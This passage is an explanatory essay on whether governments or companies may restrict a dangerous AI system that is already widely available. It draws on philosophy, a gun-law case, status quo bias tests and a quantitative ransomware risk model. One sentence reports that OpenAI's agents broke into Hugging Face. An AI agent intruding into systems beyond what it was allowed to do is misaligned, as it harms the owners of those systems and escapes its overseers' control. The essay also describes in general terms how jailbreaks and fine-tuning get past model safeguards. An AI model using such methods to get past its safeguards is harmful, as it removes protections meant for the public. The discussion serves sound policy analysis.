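# Whether to restrict a dangerous AI system that is already widely available

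## The argument and the terms it uses

A government or company may restrict an AI system that could cause mass harm, even if the system is already widely used. People who reject that claim usually argue either that a restriction comes too late because the system is already everywhere, or that the system is too useful to give up. Mass harm means death, injury or the breakdown of essential services across a large population, as in an engineered pandemic or a lasting failure of power grids. A restriction is any measure that limits who may use a released system or what they may use it for, from blocking one function to withdrawing the system entirely.

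Both objections were relevant to real decisions in 2026. In June, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to suspend its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for almost three weeks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit models that anyone can download.

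### The four premises

The case for restricting a released system rests on four premises:

1. The system could cause mass harm.
2. A restriction would still prevent some of that harm.
3. The harm prevented outweighs what people lose through the restriction.
4. Someone has a legitimate power to impose it.

The argument has four premises, concerning harm, prevention, balance and authority, and all four must hold for the same restriction. Users might lose far too much from a ban on a whole model but little from a block on questions about pathogens, so the balance depends on which restriction is proposed. Authority does too, because a company can switch off its own model but not a rival's.

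Availability is not on the list of premises. It matters mainly because it can change whether the prevention or balance premise holds. Someone who says "too late" is denying the prevention premise, while someone who says "too useful" may grant that a restriction would save lives but still reject it because the balance premise fails.

V. Anantha Nageswaran, chief economic adviser to the Indian government, made both objections in a 2026 column for Mint about bans on powerful open models. He wrote that the files have already spread and the "bad actor already has his copy". He added that almost everyone a ban would reach is honest, and that these students, researchers and start-ups also find flaws and build protections. The two objections need separate answers, because the size of the loss from restricting honest users decides the matter only if a ban would stop a few attackers. If it would stop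 none, even a small loss is reason enough to reject it.

The prevention premise, as worded, is easy to meet because it requires only that a restriction prevent some harm. To refute it, an objector would have to show that a restriction makes no difference to any would-be attacker, including the lazy and the badly equipped. Most people who say "too late" probably mean only that a restriction would make little difference, which may well be true but is compatible with the premise. The dispute then moves to balance, where a small cut in the chance of a pandemic could outweigh a good deal of inconvenience, but a small cut in the number of petty break-ins might not.

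Balancing the benefits and risks of openness also requires evidence about both. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step method for judging how much risk open models add, but warns that the method cannot settle a release decision by itself because it has no way to weigh benefits against risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists many benefits of openness but adds that they do not determine whether a developer should release any particular model.

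Someone can accept that government should have the power to block an AI system and still object to how it uses that power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic agrees that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process, but says the order it had just received did not meet that standard.

### Hosted and open-weight models

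A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The developer adjusts these weights during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so control over it depends largely on who has them.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The weights never leave the provider, which can monitor what people do with the model, change it, or withdraw it. Anthropic's Claude models work this way.

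An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both Chinese, are prominent examples. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. The two features that matter most for a decision about restriction are that the developer cannot take back copies people have already made and, by default, does not see what anyone does with them. Sites that distribute weights can delete the files, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

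The contrast between open and closed models is a little less stark in practice. Nageswaran writes that anyone can run Kimi K3 on their own computer, but Tse and colleagues write that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. At the frontier, they therefore expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Many users also run open models on rented machines, and Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosting companies know which models they are serving and could help to monitor them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

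### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the reply when a request looks harmful. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, so a cautious provider sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a safety margin and concedes that it leads to refusals for honest users.

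A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A reported jailbreak may therefore be trivial or may mean that the model's safeguards have collapsed. No provider seems able to rule jailbreaks out. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Newer models may do better or worse, but Anthropic, which would gain from claiming a perfect defence, suspects that no provider can achieve one at present.

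The provider of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak by improving its filters or closing the attacker's account. An attacker who has an open-weight model hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) until it stops refusing, and then share the altered copy. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more robust than adding safeguards afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

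Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than without it. If 10 novices in 100 can complete a dangerous laboratory step using books and web search, and 15 in 100 can when they also have the system, the uplift is five more successes per hundred. A system that only repeats what a textbook contains may produce no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. But comparing its answers with a textbook can also make a system seem safer than it is, because one that helps a beginner through a failing step gives uplift without revealing any secret. Nageswaran argues that difficulty, more than secrecy, has kept people from making pathogens, because the knowledge was in print but using it took training and a lot of trial and error.

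In the definition, "without it" could mean without any modern AI, or without this one model in a world that has many similar ones. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to a baseline, which is the state of the world used for comparison, so it depends on which baseline is chosen.

### Three meanings of "already available"

People who call a system "already available" may have any of three facts in mind, and these bear on the premises differently.

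People who call a system "widely available" may mean that this system is in wide use. Anthropic objected to the recall of Fable 5, a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it could still switch the model off for all of them because it was hosted. Wide use creates reliance, meaning the plans, work and services that people have built on a system and would lose if the provider withdrew it. Those losses have to be weighed against the benefits of a restriction, but they don't affect whether the restriction would prevent harm.

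People who call a system "already widely available" may mean that copies of it are outside anyone's control. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, so it cannot disable a copy that a hacker runs on his own machines. This casts doubt on the premise that a restriction would prevent harm, at least for attackers who already have a copy and the hardware to run it.

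Or they may mean that other systems have the same capability. Anthropic argued in the Fable 5 dispute that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws that had worried the government. If so, restricting one model encourages substitution, in which users turn to another system or method. Honest users do this too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which distributes open models, safeguards on Claude models blocked the company's investigation, and it turned to open-weight models to help, CBS News reports.

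This last meaning is the easiest to assert on thin evidence. The comparison has to cover the dangerous capability, because a rival that matches a model at writing software may be well behind or ahead of it in biology. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes DeepSeek's release policy, which compares models area by area for this reason. If the substitute is also hosted, a restriction could cover both.

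The three facts are often not all true of the same system. For example, an open-weight model that few people have noticed cannot be recalled, even though it is not widely used, and a very popular hosted model may have no equivalent.

### Released systems and new ones

Refusing to release a new system differs from restricting one that people already have. Two announcements in late 2026 concerned new releases. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Three days later DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of future models when it cannot show a margin of safety against grave risks. DeepSeek judges hosted access separately, so publishing the weights of a model that people already use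 on its website would count as a new release, which is sensible.

Restricting a released system is harder than withholding an unreleased one. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are out, so waiting preserves both options. Withdrawing a hosted model takes away something people have organised their work around, while refusing to release it only denies them gains they had hoped for. A developer also needs nobody's permission to hold back its own unreleased model, whereas an outside body that wants to pull a released one needs a legal power and a procedure that can withstand challenge.

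The released system is in one respect the easier case, because a provider that hosts a model can learn from actual use, while before release it has only tests. Anthropic, for example, found, banned and reported accounts that were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

The distinction explains positions that otherwise look inconsistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that Amodei thinks capable open-weight models are dangerous partly because nobody can recall them. It also reports his view that a US ban on using Chinese models would fix nothing, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Nageswaran gives up on recalling existing models but wants conditions on new ones that could help someone design a pathogen. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026)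 would stop the development of more powerful systems and leave the released ones alone. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues instead for waiting. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and he expects governments to ban open weights after the first small disaster. He admits that AI might progress too fast for a smaller attack to serve as a warning. His plan also depends on the distinction between released and new systems, because a ban after the first disaster could stop the release of stronger models but could not recall the ones that had already helped an attacker.

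### The questions in order

To apply the argument, a decision-maker has to answer seven questions. The question of authority comes earlier in this list than it does among the premises, because nobody can estimate what a restriction would prevent without knowing what the restriction is and who could impose it.

1. Does the fact that people already have the system settle whether they may use it?
2. Could the system cause mass harm, and what evidence shows that it could?
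3. With what baseline should one compare its risk?
4. How available is the dangerous capability, through this system or any other, and to whom?
5. Which restriction is under consideration, and who has a legitimate power to impose it?
6. How much harm would that restriction still prevent, given the copies and substitutes that exist?
7. Does the harm prevented outweigh what people would lose?

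## Why being available does not settle whether a system may be used

That people already have an AI system is a fact, while whether they may use it is a judgment. Anyone who argues from the fact to the judgment needs a premise that connects them. Written out, the argument is:

1. People already have the system.
2. If people already have a system, they may use it.
3. Therefore they may use this one.

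People who say "it's already out there" rarely state their second premise, that anything widely available may be used, perhaps because it is false as a general rule. Stolen card numbers and counterfeit medicines are easy to find online, and nobody thinks this makes them acceptable to use. A defender of the system therefore needs a narrower premise, such as that one developer's restraint would change nothing, or that a widely used product deserves some protection.

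The principle that availability does not settle permission is fairly weak. It gives no reason to restrict anything, since most of what people already have is harmless. Someone can accept it and still oppose every proposed restriction, but they have to argue that the prevention or balance premise fails, not just that people already have the system.

### The technological imperative

Critics of technology use the term "technological imperative" for the idea that if something can be done, it ought to be done. The planner Hasan Ozbekhan put this idea in the title of *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*, which reverses the old maxim of moral philosophy that "ought" implies "can". The maxim means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and reversing it would make every new ability a duty. Ozbekhan connects the reversal with a civilisation that views technology as triumphant,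 and treats the subject as a matter for normative planning, which starts from a choice of ends. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) likewise presents technology as a source of new tasks for ethics.

Many people believe that whatever can be built will be built and used by somebody. That prediction doesn't make it permissible to build or use a system, but if it is true, one person's refusal may achieve nothing. This is a more serious argument than the claim that whatever can be built should be built and used, which few people defend when it is stated outright.

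### "If I don't, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. The same reasoning would excuse almost anything, because someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Most people would reject the excuse in those cases. But if acts are right or wrong because of their consequences, it is hard to say why the excuse fails, since the victims gain nothing from the refusal.

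People sometimes say that an act makes no difference when they mean that it makes a small one. A donor who cannot end a famine may conclude that giving is pointless, even though the gift would save a life. Glover treats this as an illusion of scale, because the life matters as much as it would if nobody else were starving. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI, since one model's contribution to the worldwide risk of a pandemic could look tiny next to the total and still amount to many expected deaths.

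A harm can also be spread so thinly that no victim notices any one person's part in it. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act should count as causing a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

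The principle suits harms that build up gradually, such as a growing volume of fraud, but not harms with a sharp threshold. Glover's example of a threshold is an election, where a candidate who is going to lose by a thousand votes gains nothing from one more. Mass harm from AI probably has features of both. One attacker with one good enough system could cause a pandemic, so a second system of the same quality may help that attacker little. But it may help another attacker a good deal, if the first system refused their requests or they couldn't afford to run it.

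Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, took the subject further in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Part of his argument supports the excuse. In one example, four volunteers are ready to save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If he credits himself with an equal share of the miners, joining seems better, because it counts as saving twenty lives rather than ten. But the four would have saved the miners without him, so by joining he lets ten people die without saving anyone extra. Parfit concludes that the benefit or harm of an act is the difference between what happens if someone does it and what happens if they don't.

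A developer can use this reasoning. If a rival will certainly supply the same capability to the same people on the same day, then by Parfit's measure the developer's own release harms nobody. The important word is "certainly". Parfit thinks it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are very large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth a thought, but a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million people. His other example is voting. Suppose a vote has one chance in a hundred million of deciding a US presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit each of two hundred million Americans by an average amount *b*. The expected benefit of voting is then

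200,000,000 × *b* ÷ 100,000,000 = 2*b*.

On these figures, voting is worth the burden on the voter if the average benefit is more than half that burden. The large population cancels out the small chance.

The same arithmetic applies to a release. Let *p* be the amount by which a release would raise the chance of an attack if nobody else supplied the capability, *N* the number of people the attack would kill, and *s* the chance that someone else supplies it anyway, equally soon and to the same attackers. The expected deaths from the developer's own decision are

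(1 − *s*) × *p* × *N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in 10,000, *N* is a million and the developer is 95 per cent sure that a rival will step in. If no rival would step in, the release would cause 100 expected deaths. The 95 per cent chance of a rival reduces the expected deaths attributable to the release to five. The excuse therefore matters a great deal here, but the developer would still have to show that the benefits of its own release outweigh five expected deaths, and those benefits also shrink if the rival would provide most of them.

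### What people do together

In a harder case from Parfit's chapter, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given the other shot, neither makes a difference, so by Parfit's measure neither gunman harms the victim. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither does wrong. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one.

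Parfit later withdrew that answer. His unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) argues that the effects of single acts are enough if we judge people by what they had reason to believe when they acted. If each gunman fired without knowing about the other, each acted wrongly because he had every reason to think he was killing someone. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so each made a difference when he agreed.

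The revised answer is more useful for AI because it directs attention to what a developer knows and whom it influences. A developer may release a dangerous model on a guess that a rival will do the same. Even if the guess proves right, it doesn't justify a release that the evidence at the time did not support. Two companies that each cite the other's plans are also rather like the gunmen who made an agreement, even if the companies have agreed on nothing. If one company's announcement makes the other's release more likely, neither can treat the other's release as something that would have happened anyway.

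Parfit also considers cases without any agreement, such as pollution so severe that more of it does no further damage. If refraining requires no sacrifice, it cannot make matters worse, and it makes them better if enough other people also refrain. So one ought to refrain if there is the slightest chance that they will. In the AI industry, refraining usually does require a sacrifice, because a company that holds back may lose customers. Parfit accepts that the answer changes if the sacrifice would be pointless, so the company has to weigh its loss against the chance that its restraint will help.

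The excuse holds in some cases. Parfit imagines thirsty, wounded men in a desert, and helpers who each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply them all. While the cart has room, every pint gives each man a little more to drink, so each helper ought to contribute. Once the cart is full, another pint would only spill, so a late arrival has no reason to add one. A developer is in the late arrival's position if would-be attackers already have free access to something equally good, its own release will not influence anyone, and nobody can withdraw the alternatives. It is hard to know whether another release would add anything, and the answer depends on evidence about particular capabilities.

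Whether the excuse works also depends on who makes it. Parfit writes that when one person asks what he should do, other people's acts are part of his circumstances, but when a group asks what it should do, its members' acts are not. A single company has to take its rivals' releases as given, but a government with power over all of those companies can restrict them together. So the government cannot excuse its inaction by saying that a second domestic company would fill the gap left by the first. It can say this about a foreign developer outside its reach, at least until it has tried to reach an agreement with the developer's government.

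### The other effects of refusing

Even a refusal that leaves the total supply unchanged can have other effects. Glover points out that a scientist who turns down a weapons job could spend his time on something useful, while the person who takes the job instead might not have done anything useful otherwise. A public refusal may also lower the standing of weapons work among the scientist's colleagues, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes more generally that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

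Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. Releases of AI systems could work in a similar way if each developer cites the previous release as a precedent. A spiral could also run the other way, with each refusal making the next one easier, though this seems harder to start in a competitive industry.

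Glover doesn't think that side effects always defeat the excuse. If an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects refuses the work, the refusal may influence nobody and may do the family real harm. By the same reasoning, a leading laboratory has a weaker excuse than a small one, because others watch what it does.

A careful developer may argue that side effects favour taking part, since it will build the dangerous system more safely than the rival who would otherwise build it. Glover's scientist could similarly take the weapons research job and work as slowly as he can without losing it, so that the research goes worse than it would under a keener replacement. Glover worries about what years of such bad faith would do to the man. That worry hardly applies to a company, which can do its safety work openly. But the company's taking part makes a difference only if it is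 safer than whoever would replace it, and it is a poor judge of whether it is safer.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" is of limited help. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, argues that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every qualified biologist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but if every biologist did so only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, the result would be the same as if they had refused. A full description of the act therefore brings back the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Leaving out what others will do can lead to dangerous advice, such as telling a state to disarm alone in a nuclear stand-off.

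Fairness is a separate objection. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover's paper, describes his contrast between a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others work harder, and a person who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. A developer that releases a dangerous system while its rivals hold back is probably closer to the person who stops pushing, because the rivals lose customers to that developer.

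According to the notes, Glover also warns that if people came to believe that a wrong act is fine whenever it makes no difference, they would use the belief to rationalise terrible behaviour. One solution is to keep the belief among a few experts who will apply it properly. A private person might be able to keep it private, but a regulator that has to publish its reasons could not. Once the regulator accepts "others can do the same" from one company, every company will say it, including some for whom it is untrue. A public rule should therefore require each company to prove the claim.

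### Common use as a legal protection

In 2015, a court had to decide whether wide ownership can protect a dangerous product from a ban. Highland Park, a city in Illinois, had banned magazines that hold more than ten rounds and assault weapons, which it defined by certain features of semi-automatic guns. Arie Friedman, who had owned one of the banned rifles before the ordinance took effect, and the state rifle association challenged the ban. They relied on *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on handguns in the home. The Court had written that the Constitution protects weapons "in common use at the time", and had left room for bans on "dangerous and unusual" ones. Friedman's side argued that semi-automatic rifles are common and that people own them for lawful purposes.

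Easterbrook (2015), writing for the appeals court majority in *Friedman v. City of Highland Park*, upheld the city's ban on semi-automatic guns with large magazines. He wrote that the Thompson submachine gun, or Tommy gun, was "all too common" in Chicago during Prohibition, but that its popularity did not protect it from the federal law of 1934. He also thought it circular to judge a gun law's validity by how common the guns are, because the law determines how common they are. Few people own machine guns today because the law forbids them, and more people own semi-automatic guns with large magazines because the law, until recently, allowed them. He did not think the passage of time gives owners a right either, since a challenge to the machine-gun laws of the 1930s would not have succeeded merely because those laws were new.

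Judge Manion gave a serious reply in his dissent. He wrote that people throughout the country commonly use these weapons and that the choice of how to defend a home belongs to the person who lives there. On a view like this, common ownership is evidence that many people find a thing valuable for a lawful purpose, and a government should hesitate before overruling them. This reasoning becomes circular only if common ownership is supposed to rule out restriction however dangerous the thing is.

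Easterbrook still considered common use. He asked, among other things, whether the weapons were common in 1791, when the states ratified the right to bear arms, and whether residents still had adequate means of self-defence. Using a past date has the practical advantage that manufacturers cannot gain protection for a newer weapon by selling it widely. The Supreme Court changed its method for judging gun laws in 2022, so the case is more useful here for its reasoning than as a guide to current American law. Common use should, if anything, count for less with AI than with guns, because nobody has a constitutional right to a chatbot comparable to the right to bear arms.

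If common use did protect AI systems, developers would have a strong incentive to release early. A company that spent a year testing its model for dangerous capabilities would end the year with no users and so no protection, while a rival that skipped the tests would have both users and protection. The effect would be greater than with guns because software spreads much faster. In the Highland Park case, perhaps 9 per cent of American gun owners had an assault weapon, after manufacturers had sold semi-automatic rifles to civilians for more than a century. A hosted model may reach a larger share of internet users before a legislature has held its first hearing, and the developer of an open-weight model only has to upload the files. Regulators would also have an incentive to ban a product before anyone knew whether it was dangerous, because they would lose the power to ban it once it became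 popular.

Friedman's side also argued that the ordinance was useless because people could get the same guns elsewhere in Illinois and in neighbouring states. Easterbrook answered that most criminals commit their crimes close to home, so a local ban could still make some of those crimes less deadly. He added that, if the argument were sound, only a national authority could regulate guns. His first answer applies poorly to open-weight models, since downloading one takes the same effort from anywhere. His second applies quite well, because if suppliers abroad were reason enough to reject a restriction, no single country could ever restrict an AI system.

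Friedman's side argued that criminals would switch to legal guns that work just as well, and that the ban left residents with too few ways to defend themselves. Easterbrook replied that if criminals can find substitutes, so can law-abiding homeowners. People who oppose restricting an AI system often make the same pair of claims, that attackers will use another model and that honest users will suffer badly. Both can be true, but opponents need to explain why the substitutes would work for attackers and not for honest users. For example, an attacker may need only one dangerous function, which a crude substitute provides, while a hospital needs a reliable product that its lawyers will approve. Without such an explanation, good substitutes are a reason to expect the restriction to do less harm to honest users.

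### Testing for status quo bias

Even someone who accepts all this may feel that a system in use deserves more protection than a new one. Some of that feeling could be status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews the evidence for this bias. In one study, researchers asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, including the one they already had. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own unreliable service and 5.8 per cent wanted the better one. It is hard to believe that both groups happened to have what suited them best, even if their needs differed.

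Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. A person who thinks it would be bad to increase something, and also bad to decrease it, is claiming that the present level is better than anything near it on either side. That would be quite a coincidence, so the person needs to explain why it is true. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord devised the test to defend the genetic enhancement of intelligence, but they say it applies to changes in anything that can vary by degrees.

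For a released AI system, the variable could be how much it helps the public with work on dangerous pathogens. Someone who opposes a stricter filter on such requests should say whether they would like a looser one. If they would, they pass the test, though they now have to defend a less common view. If not, they must explain why the provider's current setting happens to be right. A good answer would be that the provider tuned the filter carefully against evidence of harm and of wrongly refused requests. The answer would be weaker if the setting dated from the launch and nobody had looked at it since. People who favour a restriction should take the test as well. If they want a filter tightened to a certain point and no further, they need a reason for stopping there.

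The test is less decisive about a complete ban. Bostrom and Ord note that its verdict becomes less definite when the proposed change is very large, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than within a narrow one. Withdrawing a model entirely is about the largest change possible, and someone can reasonably think that today's access is too generous but that no access would be worse.

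Bostrom and Ord also accept that there can be good reasons to leave things as they are. The United States keeps its customary units of measurement, though few people doubt that the metric system is better, because the expense and disruption of switching might outweigh the gain. A change might also risk a great loss for a small benefit. To address such reasons, they add a second test, which might be applied to AI as follows. Cheap laboratory equipment comes onto the market and makes it easier for a novice to misuse a model's advice, so the provider adds a filter that brings the danger back to its old level. Some years later the equipment disappears, and the provider must decide whether to remove the filter. If keeping it seems better, even though the danger is now lower than it was at the start, there is a strong case that the filter would have been worth adding even if the equipment had never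 appeared. If removing it seems better, because the refusals annoy honest users and prevent little harm, the test gives no reason to add the filter.

A simpler test than the one Bostrom and Ord propose is whether anyone would approve the system if it were new and nobody yet used it. This test cannot settle the matter alone, because it leaves out everything people would lose if the system were withdrawn, but it helps separate the reasons for keeping it. If the answer is yes, the system can be defended on its merits. If the answer is no, the only reasons to keep it are the losses and disruption that withdrawal would cause and the difficulty of recalling it, and a decision-maker can then ask how large those are.

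### What availability can properly change

Availability still matters a great deal to a decision because it affects both the prevention and balance premises. Existing copies and substitutes reduce what a restriction would achieve, though rarely to nothing, and this is the sound part of the "someone else will" argument.

Wide use also makes withdrawal more disruptive, because people come to rely on the system. A hospital may have retrained its staff to use it, and some researchers may be halfway through a project that depends on one version. These losses are real, but they are largely one-time losses from the transition, which Bostrom and Ord warn are easy to overstate against a lasting benefit. A year's notice would reduce many of them, and restricting only one dangerous function would avoid most. But if the danger is urgent, a year's notice also gives attackers another year to use the system.

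People can learn something about safety from a period of use, but less than is often claimed. Hundreds of millions of people may have used a system without any catastrophe, but nearly all of them were never going to attempt one. The relevant number is how many capable people seriously tried to cause mass harm with the system's help, which is probably small and mostly unknown. If 30 serious, independent attempts had all failed, the chance of success on each attempt could still be nearly 10 per cent, because at that rate 30 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Three failed attempts would show almost nothing. Use is much more informative about common problems, such as how often a safeguard blocks an innocent request, or how quickly people find jailbreaks and the provider fixes them. It can also provide evidence against a system if it uncovers attempts at misuse.

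Finally, people who relied on a system in good faith have a claim to fair treatment. Friedman bought his rifle when it was legal, and a start-up that built its product on a permitted model did nothing wrong either. This usually affects how a government should impose a restriction. It can give notice, allow time to move to another system, let users export their data, or exempt people whose use is safe and urgently needed. If the danger is too great to wait, it could pay compensation. The claim is weaker for people who began to rely on the system after a public warning that a restriction might come. It is weaker still for a developer that rushed its product into wide use and then cites its customers' dependence as a reason not to restrict it, though the customers keep their own claim.

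## Showing that the system could cause mass harm

If availability does not settle whether people may use a system, the case for restricting it has to start with the claim that it could cause mass harm. That claim is too vague to test, because almost any useful tool could somehow contribute to a disaster. To be testable, it must specify who might cause the harm, the steps that would lead to it, which step the system would help with, and how large the harm would be.

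In a case about pathogens, for instance, the actor might be a small group with no trained virologist. The group would obtain genetic material, grow cells, produce a virus and spread it. The system would help with the laboratory work, and the harm would be an epidemic. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a similar scenario from the research organisation RAND, in which people make a new pathogen in a laboratory, deliver it to several places and infect large populations.

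The argument can fail at any of these points. People with the skill to start a pandemic may have no wish to, and thousands of small frauds may add up to a huge loss without being mass harm. The step where the system helps is probably the easiest part to get wrong, because impressive answers about easy steps are weak evidence that the system makes mass harm much more likely. If every step must succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so raising one step's chance from *a* to *b* multiplies the overall chance by *b*/*a*. Raising an easy step from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by only 1.1, while raising the hardest step from 5 to 15 per cent triples it.

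### A risk model for ransomware

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to quantify each step from actor to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate a risk by multiplying how often someone starts an attack, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, and the resulting harm. In December 2025, SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In one of them, a ransomware attack, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies its data, encrypts the originals and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000.

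Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without useful AI by estimating how many such groups exist. They start with about 700 crews that rent ransomware from larger operators. Roughly 200 of these are the right size, and 40 per cent of those (80) attack companies of this kind. About 40 per cent of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32. Of those, 29 per cent get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten. The plausible range is one to 40 groups.

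They then estimate how many attacks each group attempts in a year. The staff time that an attack takes suggests 150, past numbers of successful attacks suggest 350, and the payouts a group would need to stay motivated suggest 400. They settle on 200, within a range of 75 to 500. About one attempt in ten succeeds technically, so the best estimate is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year.

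Multiplying this by the average damage gives the expected annual loss. The first two ranges give fewer than ten successful attacks a year at their low ends and 2,000 at their high ends, so the estimate is very uncertain even before accounting for AI.

Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that failure at any included step ends the attack. They get the one-in-ten chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each included step. Without AI, attackers gain the privileges they need about 70 per cent of the time, reach other machines 65 per cent of the time, and encrypt the files 80 per cent of the time. Those three steps alone cut the chance of success to 36 per cent.

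To estimate the effect of AI, experts have to judge how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems come from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those two, and their reasons. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. Ten numbers and five problems of increasing difficulty could require 50 judgments from each expert. To reduce the work, SaferAI did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time.

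A computer then draws a random value from each of one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across the experts. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible annual losses that reflects both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements.

Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for the easiest problem as for the hardest. Expert time was also scarce, so human experts estimated the effect of AI only in the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of cybersecurity specialist, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, and their probabilities were close to the humans'. Their estimates of quantities such as the number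 of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent.

The estimated risk with the best AI of October 2025 was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The estimated risk fell in the other two, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The model may also miss rare, very large losses, which are hard for experts to judge.

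A ransomware attack on a mid-sized company is not mass harm. In the scenario with the clearest link to mass harm, a leading hacking organisation, of the kind some states run, sabotages a regional electricity supplier with about half a million customers. Even then, tens of thousands of them would lose power for hours or days, which is serious but falls short of a lasting failure of the grid. For attacks on larger infrastructure, the simulated experts thought that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve every benchmark problem probably could. SaferAI's work is more useful as a template for such arguments than as evidence for this one, since anyone who thinks 200 attempts is too many can change that number and see how the result changes.

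### Why wide access is part of the danger

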